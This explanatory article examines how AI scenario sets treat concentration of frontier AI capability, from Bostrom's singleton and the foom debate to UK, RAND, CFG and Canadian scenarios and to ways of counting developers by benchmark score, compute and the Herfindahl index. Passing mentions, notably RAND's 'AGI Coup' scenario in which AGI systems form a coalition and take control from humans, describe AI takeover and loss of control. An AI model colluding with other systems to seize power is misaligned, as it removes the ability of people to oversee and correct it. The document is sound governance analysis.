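# Concentration of frontier AI capability as a dimension of AI scenarios

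## What do scenarios vary when they vary who holds leading AI?

People who plan for advanced artificial intelligence often work with scenarios, which are descriptions of possible futures. Scenarios differ in how soon very capable systems arrive, how hard those systems are to make safe, and who holds the best ones. The last of these dimensions is called concentration of frontier AI capability. One company may run far ahead, a handful of companies may stay level, or a government may take over the work. The "frontier" is the highest capability anyone has reached, and a frontier developer is an organisation whose best system is at or near that level. Each author has to state how near a system must be to count.

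### Scenarios, axes and forecasts

A scenario axis is an uncertain factor that an author varies to make a set of scenarios differ. Each scenario takes one value on each axis, usually with a story written around it. For example, in a post for Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI risk, Katzke gets nine scenarios by pairing each item on one published list with each item on another. The first list, from the economist Korinek, has artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever mental work people can) arriving in about five years, in about twenty, or no time soon. The second, from the AI company Anthropic, has three levels of difficulty for making AI safe.

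Planners cross these axes because the axes interact. A planner who ranked each axis separately might prefer a long wait for AGI to a short one, and would then misjudge the case where safety turns out to be easy and the wait might only delay the benefits. But every new axis multiplies the number of scenarios. Kilian and colleagues, whose study Katzke reviews, used fourteen axes and got more than fifteen million combinations.

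A forecaster puts a probability on an outcome, while a scenario planner asks how a strategy would fare in each of several futures, without first settling which will happen. Katzke turns to scenarios because forecasts about AI have a poor record. Surveyed experts disagree widely, and their answers shift with the wording of the question. According to one analysis, predictions about AI only narrowly beat chance in a 2019 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. Mühlbacher and Scoblic judged forecasts on a different set of AI questions more favorably, though they agreed that such questions tend to be harder than most. In a later tournament, specialists debated existential risk for months with "superforecasters", people with unusually good track records, but the two groups' views on AI did not converge.

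Planners who use scenarios still need probabilities. Katzke expects that most strategies will work in some scenarios and fail in others. If a strategy works when one company leads but fails when five are level, somebody has to judge which of those is more likely. By comparing scenarios, planners can find out which question to put to forecasters.

Katzke calls an axis a "strategic parameter", a term he takes from the governance researcher Matthijs Maas. Maas used the term in *Strategic perspectives on long-term AI governance* (2022) and defined it in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (2023) as a feature of the world that does much to determine what sort of problem AI governance is, and therefore which remedies are worth trying. He sorts these features into technical parameters (such as how soon advanced AI comes), deployment parameters (which actors develop it, and how they are distributed)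 and governance parameters (which policy instruments work). Concentration is mostly a deployment parameter, although one aspect of it, the power of governments over developers, also belongs with the governance parameters.

Katzke adds that a parameter that is fixed for one actor can be a lever for another. This matters for concentration because a small research charity has to take the number of frontier developers as given, while a government that can block or order mergers can change it.

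### Concentration of what?

An author who writes that AI is "concentrated" may mean that few organisations can build the most capable systems, that few people are allowed to use them, or that few people decide what the systems do. One of these can easily be true without the others.

Building, using and controlling leading AI can each be concentrated to a different degree. If only one company can build the best model but it sells access to anyone with a credit card, building is fully concentrated and use is widespread, yet the company still decides which requests the model refuses and can cut off any customer. If the company also publishes the model's trained parameters so that anyone can download and run it (an open-weight model), there is still only one builder, but each user decides what their own copy does. If ten equally good developers all need a licence from the same international agency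 before they may release anything, building is spread out but the agency holds much of the control.

The existing literature tends to treat these together. Maas's companion review, *Advanced AI governance*, puts who will develop advanced AI and how they will use it under the single heading of deployment parameters. That grouping is reasonable for sorting a large literature but less useful for building a scenario, since a reader who is told only that AI is "concentrated" cannot work out whether a customer, an employee or a minister would have any say.

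Four components describe more fully who holds leading AI. The number of developers is how many organisations are at the frontier. The leader's margin, or lead, is the distance between the most capable developer and the next, which an author might express in months, test points, computing power or research speed. A follower is a developer that is behind and trying to catch up. Outside control is the power governments have over a developer's work, from none at all to full ownership. Inside control is how many people within the developer can direct its most capable systems, and who can stop them. A configuration is the set of values for all four components at one moment.

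The number of developers and the leader's margin describe who can build frontier AI, and outside and inside control of developers describe who makes the decisions. Who can use the AI is not a separate component, because whoever controls a developer normally also decides who gets access. Open-weight models are the exception, since nobody can recall their parameters after release. A scenario with an open-weight model near the frontier therefore has to mention it separately.

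### Three worlds with the same AI

Comparing three invented worlds with the same technology shows what the components do. In each world, the best AI system can do most of the work of a research laboratory and can find and exploit flaws in most of the world's software. The comparison considers who could halt development and who could misuse the system.

In a scenario where one company is a year ahead of its nearest follower, its chief executive can halt work at the frontier with one decision, and perhaps its board can too. The home government can do the same if it has the legal power, and it has to order only one firm to stop. The halt delays further progress at the frontier by about a year, because followers keep working and by then reach the point where the leader stopped. The misuse risk comes from people inside the company who can direct the system without a colleague noticing, and there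 may be five of them or five hundred. Nobody outside has a comparable system with which to detect what they are doing or defend against it.

In a world with three equally capable leading firms, no single firm can halt AI development. If one stops, the other two carry on and it loses its place. A halt requires an agreement among all three or action by a government with authority over them, or by two governments if one firm is abroad. There are also more people who could misuse the technology. Suppose each firm independently has a one-in-twenty chance of employing someone able and willing to do so. The chance that at least one of the three does is about one in seven. But the victims can turn to the other two firms, whose systems are just as good. Attempts at misuse are therefore more likely, but perhaps less likely to succeed. Which effect is bigger depends on whether the technology favours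 attack or defence, which can't be determined from the number of firms.

In the last world, a single government project is a year ahead of everyone else. The head of government can halt it, and a legislature may be able to by refusing to fund it. In the one-company world, the state could in principle use its police and courts to step in if the company misused its AI. Here the state that would have investigated misuse owns the project, and it also commands an army. But a constitutional state has judges, auditors and elections, which a private company mostly lacks, so the risk of misuse depends heavily on which state runs the project.

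The one-company world and the government world have the same number of developers and the same margin, so a scheme that recorded only those two things would group them together, even though the answers to both questions are quite different in each. Internal control can also change the answers. If the company in the one-company world required three officers, including one from outside the firm, to approve any new use of the system, a lone wrongdoer would find it much harder to misuse, but the chief executive could still call a halt as easily as before.

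### Where the vocabulary comes from

Much of the language for these scenarios predates the companies now at the frontier. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) used "singleton" for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency could prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful machine, or even a moral code that everybody followed and enforced.

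Bostrom thought any of these singletons could solve coordination problems that a world of independent powers fails to solve, such as how to end an arms race. But a bad singleton, he warned, would have no neighbours to overtake it, invade it or take in its emigrants, as can happen when one state among many goes bad. He thought a singleton was a plausible result if one agency gained a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI, since it could use the lead to keep others from catching up.

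The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether one AI project could ever get such a lead, first in blog posts in late 2008 and then in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the exchange. "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves itself very fast. Yudkowsky expected "a fast, local increase in capability", according to a summary quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, with "fast" meaning weeks or hours. Hanson thought this possible but unlikely. He found the speed hardest to believe, because the whole increase would take less time than usually separates one team from the next. A two-week lead is decisive if the increase takes a week, but hardly matters if it takes ten years.

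Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed because they had different views of where capability comes from. Hanson held that it comes mainly from a large stock of detailed knowledge, which no small team can assemble alone and which tends to leak. The regions that industrialised first gained an advantage, but they needed trading partners and others copied them. Yudkowsky held that a few insights into design could put one AI project far ahead of the rest. He pointed to humans, who far surpassed every other species even though their brains differ only modestly in design from those of chimpanzees.

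Hanson also listed factors that affect how far the best competitor in any field will outstrip the second best. Leaked information and shared standards narrow the gap, while giving resources to previous winners widens it. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added other factors, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. One of Hanson's factors, the number of competitors, connects two of the components above. With more competitors, the best beats the second best by less but beats the average by more. For example, suppose each team's result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With two teams, on average, the winner finishes about 0.33 ahead of second place and 0.17 ahead of the average team. With nine, those leads are 0.1 and 0.4. But if a team occasionally does many times better than anyone else, the gap between first and second can grow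 with more entrants, because there are more chances of such a result.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom took a position closer to Yudkowsky's. He thought the transition from human-level AI to AI far beyond that level was more likely to take between minutes and years than decades. In that case, unless projects had joined forces beforehand, one would probably make the transition alone and gain a "decisive strategic advantage". *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* quotes him as defining this as a superiority sufficient for "complete world domination". He also considered outcomes in which no project gained this advantage, which he called multipolar.

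International relations scholars already used "unipolar" for a world with one great power and "multipolar" for a world with several. Applied to AI, a unipolar world is one in which a single actor holds far more capability than any other, and a multipolar world is one in which several hold comparable amounts. These terms describe how capability is distributed, whereas "singleton", in Bostrom's sense, means a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A world can therefore be unipolar without a singleton, as when one company has a two-year lead but still pays its taxes and obeys court orders. A singleton could also have a multipolar AI industry, for example if a world federation licensed twenty equal developers.

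## How do published scenario sets turn concentration into an axis?

An author who wants scenarios to differ in who holds leading AI has to decide what each end of the axis means and what to count in between. Four scenario sets from 2025 and 2026 do this quite differently. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which civil servants use to test policies, gives each of its five futures a score from 1 to 5. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), written for the American research organisation RAND, sorts eight futures into two rows. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, asked a series of yes-or-no questions about each possible future. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026), a report on a workshop with Canadian officials, uses a variable with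 three example values.

| Source | Axis | Concentrated end | Dispersed end | Unit counted | Scale | What else is packed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science | Distribution and model access | A few companies and countries monopolise the frontier | Many companies and countries compete there | Companies and countries together | 1 to 5 | Gap between open and closed models, price, restrictions on release |
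| Pavel and colleagues | Centralisation of AGI development | One actor leads | Multiple actors race closely | Mostly states, sometimes companies | Two rows | Closeness of the race |
| CFG | Clear front-runner, with separate questions on the US lead over China and on open-weight models | One developer is at least a year ahead | No developer is a year ahead | Developers of any kind | Yes or no | Little, but no question counts developers |
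| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | Actors | A single leader | Many actors | Frontier developers | Three example values | Distance between developers |

### Companies, countries, openness and price in one score

The Government Office for Science scores its futures on six "critical uncertainties", factors that are important and hard to predict: capability, distribution and model access, security, adoption, labour displacement, and global cooperation. Concentration falls under distribution and model access. A future scores 1 if a few companies and countries monopolise frontier development, closed systems far outperform open-weight ones, and high prices and restricted releases keep the public from using the best AI. It scores 5 if many companies and countries compete at the frontier, open and closed systems are about equally good, and everybody can afford the best ones. The ends of the scale are the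 extremes the office considers plausible by 2030, so a score of 1 need not mean a literal monopoly.

| Future | Score | Who leads | Open-weight models | Price and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 3 | The US, narrowly, with China gaining | Gap has narrowed | Price competition makes AI widely affordable |
| Open Frontier | 5 | A range of US, European and Chinese providers | Gap has narrowed a lot | Affordable |
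| Augmented Growth | 3 | Several US companies | Gap has partly narrowed | Scarce computing power limits use of the best systems |
| Transformation Economy | 1 | Two US companies | About 18 months behind | Cheap for most uses, expensive for heavy research |
| Take-Off | 2 | One US public-private partnership, with China close behind | Further behind than before | The public gets affordable systems about six months behind the frontier |

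Slow Burn and Augmented Growth both score 3, but for different reasons, so the score doesn't show how much AI is available or how many countries compete to supply it. In Slow Burn, AI progress slows after 2028, developers compete on price, and China may overtake the United States. In Augmented Growth, progress continues, the leading companies are all American, and organisations have to ration their use of AI because there is too little computing power. A British hospital manager could get as much AI as the hospital wanted in Slow Burn but not in Augmented Growth. A British diplomat would deal with two competing supplier countries in Slow Burn and a single dominant one in Augmented Growth.

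This is a general problem with scores that combine several things, and it is worst in the middle of the scale. Suppose an analyst scored the number of developers, the openness of models and their affordability separately, each from 1 to 5, and then rounded the average. Of the 125 possible combinations, 55 would come out as 3, but only four as 1 and four as 5. Those 55 would include both a world with many developers whose systems only the rich can afford and a world with one developer that sells cheaply to everyone.

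The office gives no rule for combining the parts, and it doesn't seem to have averaged them. Transformation Economy has two leading firms and a long open-weight lag, but AI there is affordable for most purposes. An average would give it about 2, but it scores 1, so price probably counted for less than the other parts.

Take-Off's score is harder to explain. In this scenario, the leading American companies have merged into a partnership with the government, which controls who gets the best systems and uses them first. Its allies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK) get limited access several months later, and the public has to wait several months more. The office writes that "extreme power is concentrated" in this partnership, yet it scores Take-Off as slightly less concentrated than Transformation Economy, where two private companies lead. One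 possible reason is that China is close behind in Take-Off. Take-Off is the more concentrated of the two by number of American developers, but it may be the less concentrated by number of countries near the frontier. The axis covers "companies and countries" with no rule for which matters more when the two counts conflict.

They differ in Open Frontier too. That world gets the maximum score because many developers in many countries compete. But in most regions outside the US and Europe, Chinese systems are the default and China sets the standards in practice, so many customers depend on one country.

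Slow Burn's score is also inconsistent. Its own page lists it as 3, but an annex on changes since the previous edition lists it as rising from 1 to 2. A one-point difference matters little in itself, but because there is no rule for the score, a reader can't work out which figure is right.

Outside control and the leader's margin, two of the four components that describe who holds leading AI, are missing from the descriptions of the scale's ends. The annex on distribution and model access covers whether private companies will keep making the decisions or governments will take over, which is among the biggest differences between Take-Off and the other futures. But a government takeover has no fixed effect on the score. As for the leader's margin, the office asks how durable advantages will be when it introduces the axis. It later returns to the idea with a "shock", an unexpected event that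 planners can add to any of the futures, in which a company gains an edge and, contrary to expectation, the others fail to catch up.

### From thirty-two combinations to five

The British axis has changed since the office built its first set of scenarios in 2023. That set had five critical uncertainties, and the one for concentration was "ownership, access and constraints". More than seventy experts contributed. The office wrote two extreme outcomes for each uncertainty, which gave 32 combinations. It then compared every outcome with every other and removed combinations that were implausible or incoherent. This procedure, called morphological analysis, left 13. The experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative, and the office wrote a full narrative for each.

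For the 2026 edition, the office kept the method and most of the structure but rewrote the evidence and the narratives. It moved "constraints" (limits on computing power, data and algorithms) to the capability axis, where it saw a more direct connection. It also separated labour displacement from adoption, to distinguish how AI affects jobs from how widely people use it.

The same argument applies to distribution and model access, which combines who can build the best AI with who can afford it. But the office had a practical reason to stop splitting axes. Each axis has two ends, so separate axes for developers, openness and price would have raised the number of combinations from 64 to 256. A set that a busy department can read has to combine some factors, but publishing the separate scores next to the combined one would take very little extra work.

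### Two rows and eight futures at RAND

Pavel and colleagues wanted to show American policymakers how AGI could change the balance of power between states. They built eight scenarios from two axes, crossing two degrees of centralisation with four geopolitical outcomes. Development is centralised if a single actor or small coalition carries it out, and decentralised if multiple actors do or if the ability to build AGI is widespread. The four outcomes are that AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because somebody halts development.

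The focus on centralisation came largely from 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, some of them former policymakers. The team showed them draft scenarios sorted by whether attempts to govern AGI had succeeded or failed, but the interviewees kept coming back to how centralised development would be. Many thought that a world with few AGI systems might be easier to govern, and that in a world with many, untrustworthy people would get hold of them. They also thought governments could influence centralisation, for example through export controls on chips, rules about who may do AI research, or a choice between funding a few developers and funding many. That made the axis attractive to the team, since American policy might influence what Katzke calls a strategic parameter.

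In their grid, Pavel and colleagues label one row "Multiple actors tightly race to develop AGI" and the other "One actor leads AGI development". The labels combine the number of actors with the distance between them. Suppose ten companies are working on AGI and one is two years ahead. One actor leads, which suggests the centralised row, but there are also multiple actors, and they are not in a tight race. A reader could place this plausible scenario in either row.

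The scenarios within each row differ a good deal as a result. The decentralised row includes Cold War 2, in which AGI is so expensive that only large firms and states can build it, and the United States and China end up level. It also includes The Wild Frontier, in which AGI is cheap and states, corporations and perhaps even individuals build their own. The same row therefore covers anything from two serious actors to too many to count. In a third scenario from that row, companies and laboratories in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all develop AGI. America and its allies then restrict access to chips and data, and the gap between them and their rivals widens into a clear lead, but the scenario is still in the "tightly race" row.

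The single actor in the centralised row differs between scenarios. In The New '90s it is a country. American companies work under the direct control of the US government, and everyone else is more than a year behind. In The AGI Coup, a few well-resourced companies race each other and cautious ones fall behind, which looks more like the other row. A single actor appears only at the end, when the AGI systems form a coalition and take control from the humans.

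Pavel and colleagues say that their two axes "are not fully independent". Centralisation affects who gains power, and political decisions affect centralisation. Technical change can affect both axes. If training becomes cheap, more actors can build powerful AI, and it gets harder for the United States or anyone else to dominate. They therefore discuss how the axes might interact in each scenario.

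The authors present their scenarios as a demonstration that centralisation is a "crucial determinant" of geopolitical outcomes. But they filled every cell of the grid, so all four outcomes, including an American win and an American loss, occur under both centralised and decentralised development. The grid therefore gives no reason to think centralisation decides the outcome. Centralisation might still make one outcome much more probable than another, but the authors chose scenarios for their impact rather than their likelihood and gave no probabilities. The support for the claim is the interviewees' opinion.

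The rows differ in more than centralisation. The United States comes out ahead in both the decentralised scenario with allied democracies and The New '90s. In the decentralised scenario, AGI favours neither attack nor defence, and Washington lets it spread among allies. In The New '90s, AI is much better at finding security flaws than at fixing them, so the government takes control to stop it spreading. Because the balance between attack and defence helps determine how centralised development becomes in these scenarios, comparing them mixes the effect of centralisation with the effect of that balance.

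### Separate questions with stated thresholds

CFG began with 25 factors that might shape the future of AI and kept nine. It wanted factors that would change important decisions and were, as far as possible, not causes or effects of one another. It then turned each of the nine into a statement that is either true or false of a given world. Three of them bear directly on concentration:

- There is a clear front-runner, meaning that one developer (a company, a government project or an international consortium) is at least a year ahead of its competitors.
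- The US lead over China is narrow, meaning that the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one.
- Powerful open-weight models exist, meaning that anyone can obtain the weights of at least one model trained with more than 10^27 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer.

Two more questions concern governments. One is whether the United States and China have both launched large national efforts to outcompete each other, by spending more than $10 billion, nationalising companies or forming far-reaching partnerships with them. The other is whether at least twenty countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have signed a binding agreement to restrict the most powerful models.

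This makes a scenario's assumptions clearer. A person who disagrees with CFG about open-weight models can change that answer without changing the one about the front-runner. The thresholds also let people check later whether a statement has come true. CFG gives a reason for each one. It thinks a clear front-runner would have more time to spend on safety, and that governments would find it easier to intervene.

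True-or-false statements also lose information. A developer with an eleven-month lead doesn't count as a clear front-runner, so it falls in the same class as one that is level with five rivals. More seriously, none of the nine statements is about the number of developers. "No clear front-runner" is true of a world with two equal companies and of a world with twenty. In Silicon Blackmail, one of the two endings of CFG's Big AI storyline, development ends up with "a few private companies". The answers to the nine statements would not distinguish this oligopoly from a crowded market in which nobody is a year ahead.

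Nine true-or-false statements give 512 combinations. CFG looked at pairs and triplets of answers and removed combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It grouped the rest into about ten storylines and later revised them in response to events and comments from a panel of twenty experts. For example, CFG had assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict, and after the comments it added an ending in which the two sides stay hostile but avoid war. After the Chinese company DeepSeek and others released competitive open-weight models, it added an ending with a more dispersed set of developers.

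One of CFG's rules removes any world that has both a clear front-runner and a narrow US lead over China, unless there is also an international agreement. This is sound if the front-runner is American, because a company that is a year ahead of everyone is a year ahead of China. With an agreement, the front-runner could be an international consortium that is ahead of both countries. But the rule also removes worlds in which a Chinese company is a year ahead of everyone, and these are consistent. CFG's definitions count the US lead as narrow when the best American developer is less than a year ahead, which includes being behind. The rule removes 64 of the 512 combinations. These are the worlds in which China or a third country has a clear lead and there is no agreement.

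CFG probably didn't intend this. In its explanation of the rule, it describes a narrow US lead as one of "at least 1 year", the reverse of its definition. On that reading, an American front-runner would be consistent with the US lead, and there would be no reason to remove anything. CFG could have avoided the problem by stating that the gap between the two countries is less than a year in either direction.

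### A variable that matters in one branch

The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, ran the workshop in Ottawa in March 2025 with the Privy Council Office, which supports the Canadian prime minister and cabinet. About thirty people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from industry. Cass-Beggs and da Mota had built scenarios for the workshop from three variables: how fast capabilities grow, how reliably people can control the systems, and "actors", which they define as the number of frontier developers and the distance between them. Their examples for "actors" are many actors, several close competitors and a single leader.

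As in the RAND grid, the number of developers and the distance between them share one variable, and a field of many developers with one far in front fits two of the three examples. But Cass-Beggs and da Mota use the variable more sparingly, to separate only two of their five scenarios for 2030. Both involve artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far beyond human ability, that people can control. In Hypercompetition there are two or more such systems, and the main danger is an AI-driven war. In Hyperpower there is just one, and the main danger is global tyranny. The other three scenarios, which the number of developers does not help distinguish, are a stall in AI progress, a world of advanced AI short of human level, and a world in which "one or more" superintelligences are beyond anyone's control.

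Cass-Beggs and da Mota bring in the actors only after control has succeeded. This keeps the set small and makes some sense, since it may not matter much who owns a superintelligence that nobody can control. But the number of developers might affect which scenario comes about, because developers in a close race could cut corners on control. The set doesn't account for that effect.

The two scenarios are also defined by the number of superintelligences, whereas the variable counts developers. One company could run two superintelligences, or three governments could share one. Hyperpower in particular covers several arrangements. The policy recommendations include checks inside companies, so that a chief executive and a few allies cannot seize control of AI, checks inside states against a single political or military leader, and checks between states against a single country. All three abuses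 could happen in a world with one controllable superintelligence, and a safeguard against one may not prevent the others. For example, a company's board might restrain its chief executive but would be little help against the head of a government that had taken over the company.

### Which combinations are missing

When people pick scenarios by hand, they can leave out whole regions of the future without noticing. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, give an example from US emergency planning: 12 of 15 national planning scenarios were about terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities that planners thought the country needed. To avoid such gaps, they fix three yes-or-no axes in advance, such as whether somebody intended the harm, and look for a scenario for each of the eight combinations. Where several scenarios fit, they take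 the most severe. They do this for each of four classes of threat: loss of control over AI, biological attacks, cyberattacks and "power concentration".

Concentration here is the harm that a government has to respond to, whereas in the other sets it is a condition of the world in which harms occur. Either can exist without the other. A small group could use AI to seize power while three companies were level at the frontier, and a single company could hold a long lead without abusing it. Mengesha and colleagues judged that each of their scenarios could happen in at least two of the five British futures. Nine of the ten possible pairs of those futures have different scores for distribution and model access, so many of these crises can probably arise at more than one level of concentration. The team was small and its judgement was a first pass, and the scenarios fit Take-Off better than Slow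 Burn.

Their pilot gives slight reason to think that concentration suits crisis planning less well than the other threats do. None of the government capabilities they had rated was indispensable for one scenario, PC-04, which seems from its label to belong to the power-concentration class. They suggest that either their list was incomplete or the problem doesn't call for an emergency response. The second explanation would make sense if power builds up gradually, with no moment at which anyone would declare a crisis. But the team had rated only 13 of its 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and the other 52 could easily include an indispensable one.

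Their rule of covering every combination is a useful check on the other sets. In the British set, the Government Office for Science gives two futures the lowest score for capability, two the middle score and one the highest. Distribution scores above 3 appear only among the slow futures. The set has no future in which AI matches most people at most mental tasks and many developers in many countries can build it. The office argues that rapid progress is likely to need so much data and computing power that only the largest companies can keep up, while a slowdown gives open-weight developers time to close the gap, though it adds that this might not happen. But the office also writes in its own glossary that axes should be independent of each other, and in this set it comes close to treating concentration as a consequence of capability.

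The omission carries over to the people who use the scenarios. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted them, it assumed advanced AI and chose Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. Those have distribution scores of 3, 1 and 2, so this assumption also excluded the only future with a dispersed frontier. The department also changed the meaning of the axis, so that "access" became a question of whether the health system has the infrastructure and skills to deploy AI at scale, and what it would then depend on. That is a sensible question for a health department, but it no longer covers how many companies are at the frontier.

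CFG left out different futures, those in which powerful open-weight models exist but large-scale misuse does not follow. It considered them plausible, but thought misuse was more relevant to policymakers and wanted to keep the set manageable. The British Open Frontier scenario likewise has a security score of only 2, with frequent cyberattacks and occasional rogue systems. Because wide access to AI always comes with serious misuse in both sets, a reader of either may conclude that access always leads to misuse, when the pattern results from the choice of scenarios.

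Pavel and colleagues describe a world of cheap and widespread AGI, The Wild Frontier, which is also chaotic. Their one reassuring scenario with several AGI developers is the coalition of democracies, in which America and its allies keep chips and data from their rivals and pull ahead.

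## How should frontier developers be counted?

A scenario builder who counts three frontier developers needs a rule for excluding a fourth. None of the four scenario sets has such a rule. A developer might count if its best model is within a set number of test points or months of the leading model, or if it has trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power, or "compute". Instead of using a cut-off, an analyst can weight each developer by its share of compute or revenue.

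### Points and months

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, combines the results of many tests into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In late October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra level at 169, with Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon at 166. The best open-weight models have been further back, by an average of 8 points or four months since January, according to Epoch AI. The number of frontier developers in October therefore depends on the cut-off:

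| Cut-off | Frontier developers, late October 2026 | Who |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2 | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| 3 points | 3 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| 3 months | 3 | The same three |
| 6 months | 3 or more | The same three, and perhaps an open-weight developer |
| 1 year | Probably at least 4 | The same three and at least one open-weight developer |

The difference between two developers and three is within measurement error. Epoch's 90% interval for o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, ran from 145.3 to 148.5, which is wider than 3 points. An analyst also has to use scores from a single edition of the index, because Epoch recalculates every score when it adds new results. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Astra 166, the same as Argon's score in October. The October edition has Google 3 points behind OpenAI, but comparing the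 two scores of 166 would suggest that Google had caught up.

Counts based on released models also fluctuate with release dates. In early September Google's newest model scored 157, so Google missed a three-point cut-off until it released Argon in October. It was presumably working on Argon in September and had never stopped being a serious competitor. A scenario builder could smooth out these fluctuations by counting any developer that met the cut-off within the past year.

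Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced by an average of 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, Google's 3-point gap equals about two and a half months, and the 8-point gap for open-weight models equals about seven months. But Epoch's direct estimate of the open-weight gap is four months. Epoch presumably measures how long ago a closed model first reached the same score, which gives a different result from the average pace because the frontier moves in jumps. The two methods disagree, so the six-month row in the table has no firm number.

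The count also depends on which test is used. Lee puts Astra two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind it on software engineering. With a two-point cut-off, Astra is at the frontier overall but not in software engineering. On cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the closed frontier, so it would narrowly miss a six-month cut-off. On the index published by Artificial Analysis (2026), Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was within three points of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in July. A three-point cut-off on that index would have put Moonshot at the frontier, although three points on it are not the same distance as three points on Epoch's.

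The leading models have changed since October. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) puts Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at the top of the ECI. On the Artificial Analysis index, Fable 5.2 moved past Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with a score of 65, according to the PYMNTS trade news report *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. In late November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own set of 206 tasks, from fields such as chip design, biology and finance, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep overtaking one another, so three is probably a more stable count than one or two.

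### Training compute

Regulators have often preferred to go by training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, described 10^26 FLOP as the emerging threshold for extra scrutiny. The main argument for using compute is that developers can report the planned amount before training, whereas governments often learn what a model can do only after the developer has trained or even released it.

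But a fixed threshold gets easier to cross. The compute in frontier training runs has been growing four- to fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). At that pace, a developer that trails the leader by eighteen months uses about a tenth as much compute, and it crosses any fixed threshold eighteen months after the leader. The count therefore rises even if nobody catches up. Belfield notes that the threshold should rise over time so that it covers only a few systems.

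This rule is also hard to apply now because Epoch has little data on the training compute of closed frontier models since early 2025. Belfield judged in 2024 that the high cost of training would leave five to ten companies for regulators to watch.

Epoch AI's own *AI Chip Users* (2026) uses a looser definition with no threshold. It includes the developers with the most compute, as well as those with less that are still globally competitive in capability or technical progress, such as the leading Chinese companies. So far it has estimates for only five developers, all American, because Epoch's researchers know the US industry better. The five rows in its data are therefore not a count of the world's frontier developers.

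### Shares and effective numbers

Any cut-off treats a developer just inside it as equal to the leader and a developer just outside it as nothing. Economists avoid this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared shares of everyone in a market:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

H is 1 if one developer has everything and 1/n if n developers have equal shares. The inverse, 1/H, is the effective number of actors, meaning the number of equal-sized developers that would produce the same H. Squaring the shares gives large developers more weight, so a newcomer with a 1% share adds only 0.0001 to the sum. H is also the probability that two chips drawn at random, with replacement, belong to the same developer.

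Suppose three developers have 50%, 30% and 20% of the compute. H is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, and the effective number is 2.6. Now suppose one developer has 60% and four others have 10% each. H is 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40, and the effective number is 2.5. The effective numbers nearly match, but the leader has 1.7 times as much compute as its nearest rival in the first case and six times as much in the second. The rivals in the first case could equal the leader by pooling their compute, while those in the second would together have only two-thirds as much. A scenario that gives an effective number should therefore also give the leader's margin.

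Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) provides the data to try this on real developers. It estimates how much compute each of the five used at the end of 2025 for research, training and running models, measured as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip.

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
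| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4% | 0.081 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8% | 0.067 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4% | 0.038 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3% | 0.026 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0% | 0.010 |

The squared compute shares add up to 0.22, which gives about 4.5 effective developers. A three-point cut-off gives only three. The compute measure is higher because Meta and SpaceXAI have plenty of compute even when their models are not among the best. The largest uncertainty is how Google divides its chips between DeepMind and everything else. If DeepMind's compute is at the top of its interval and the other developers stay at their medians, the effective number falls to 4.1.

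Because the calculation includes only five developers, the effective number could not have been above five, and a result of 4.5 mostly means that they are fairly similar in size. The result would be quite different if their shares were calculated from the world total, which Epoch roughly estimates at 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. The five had about 38% of that, and the squares of their individual shares add up to 0.033. If many small users had the rest, the effective number would be about 31. But the rest includes the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see, which have little to do with frontier AI, so the world total is a poor denominator for counting frontier developers.

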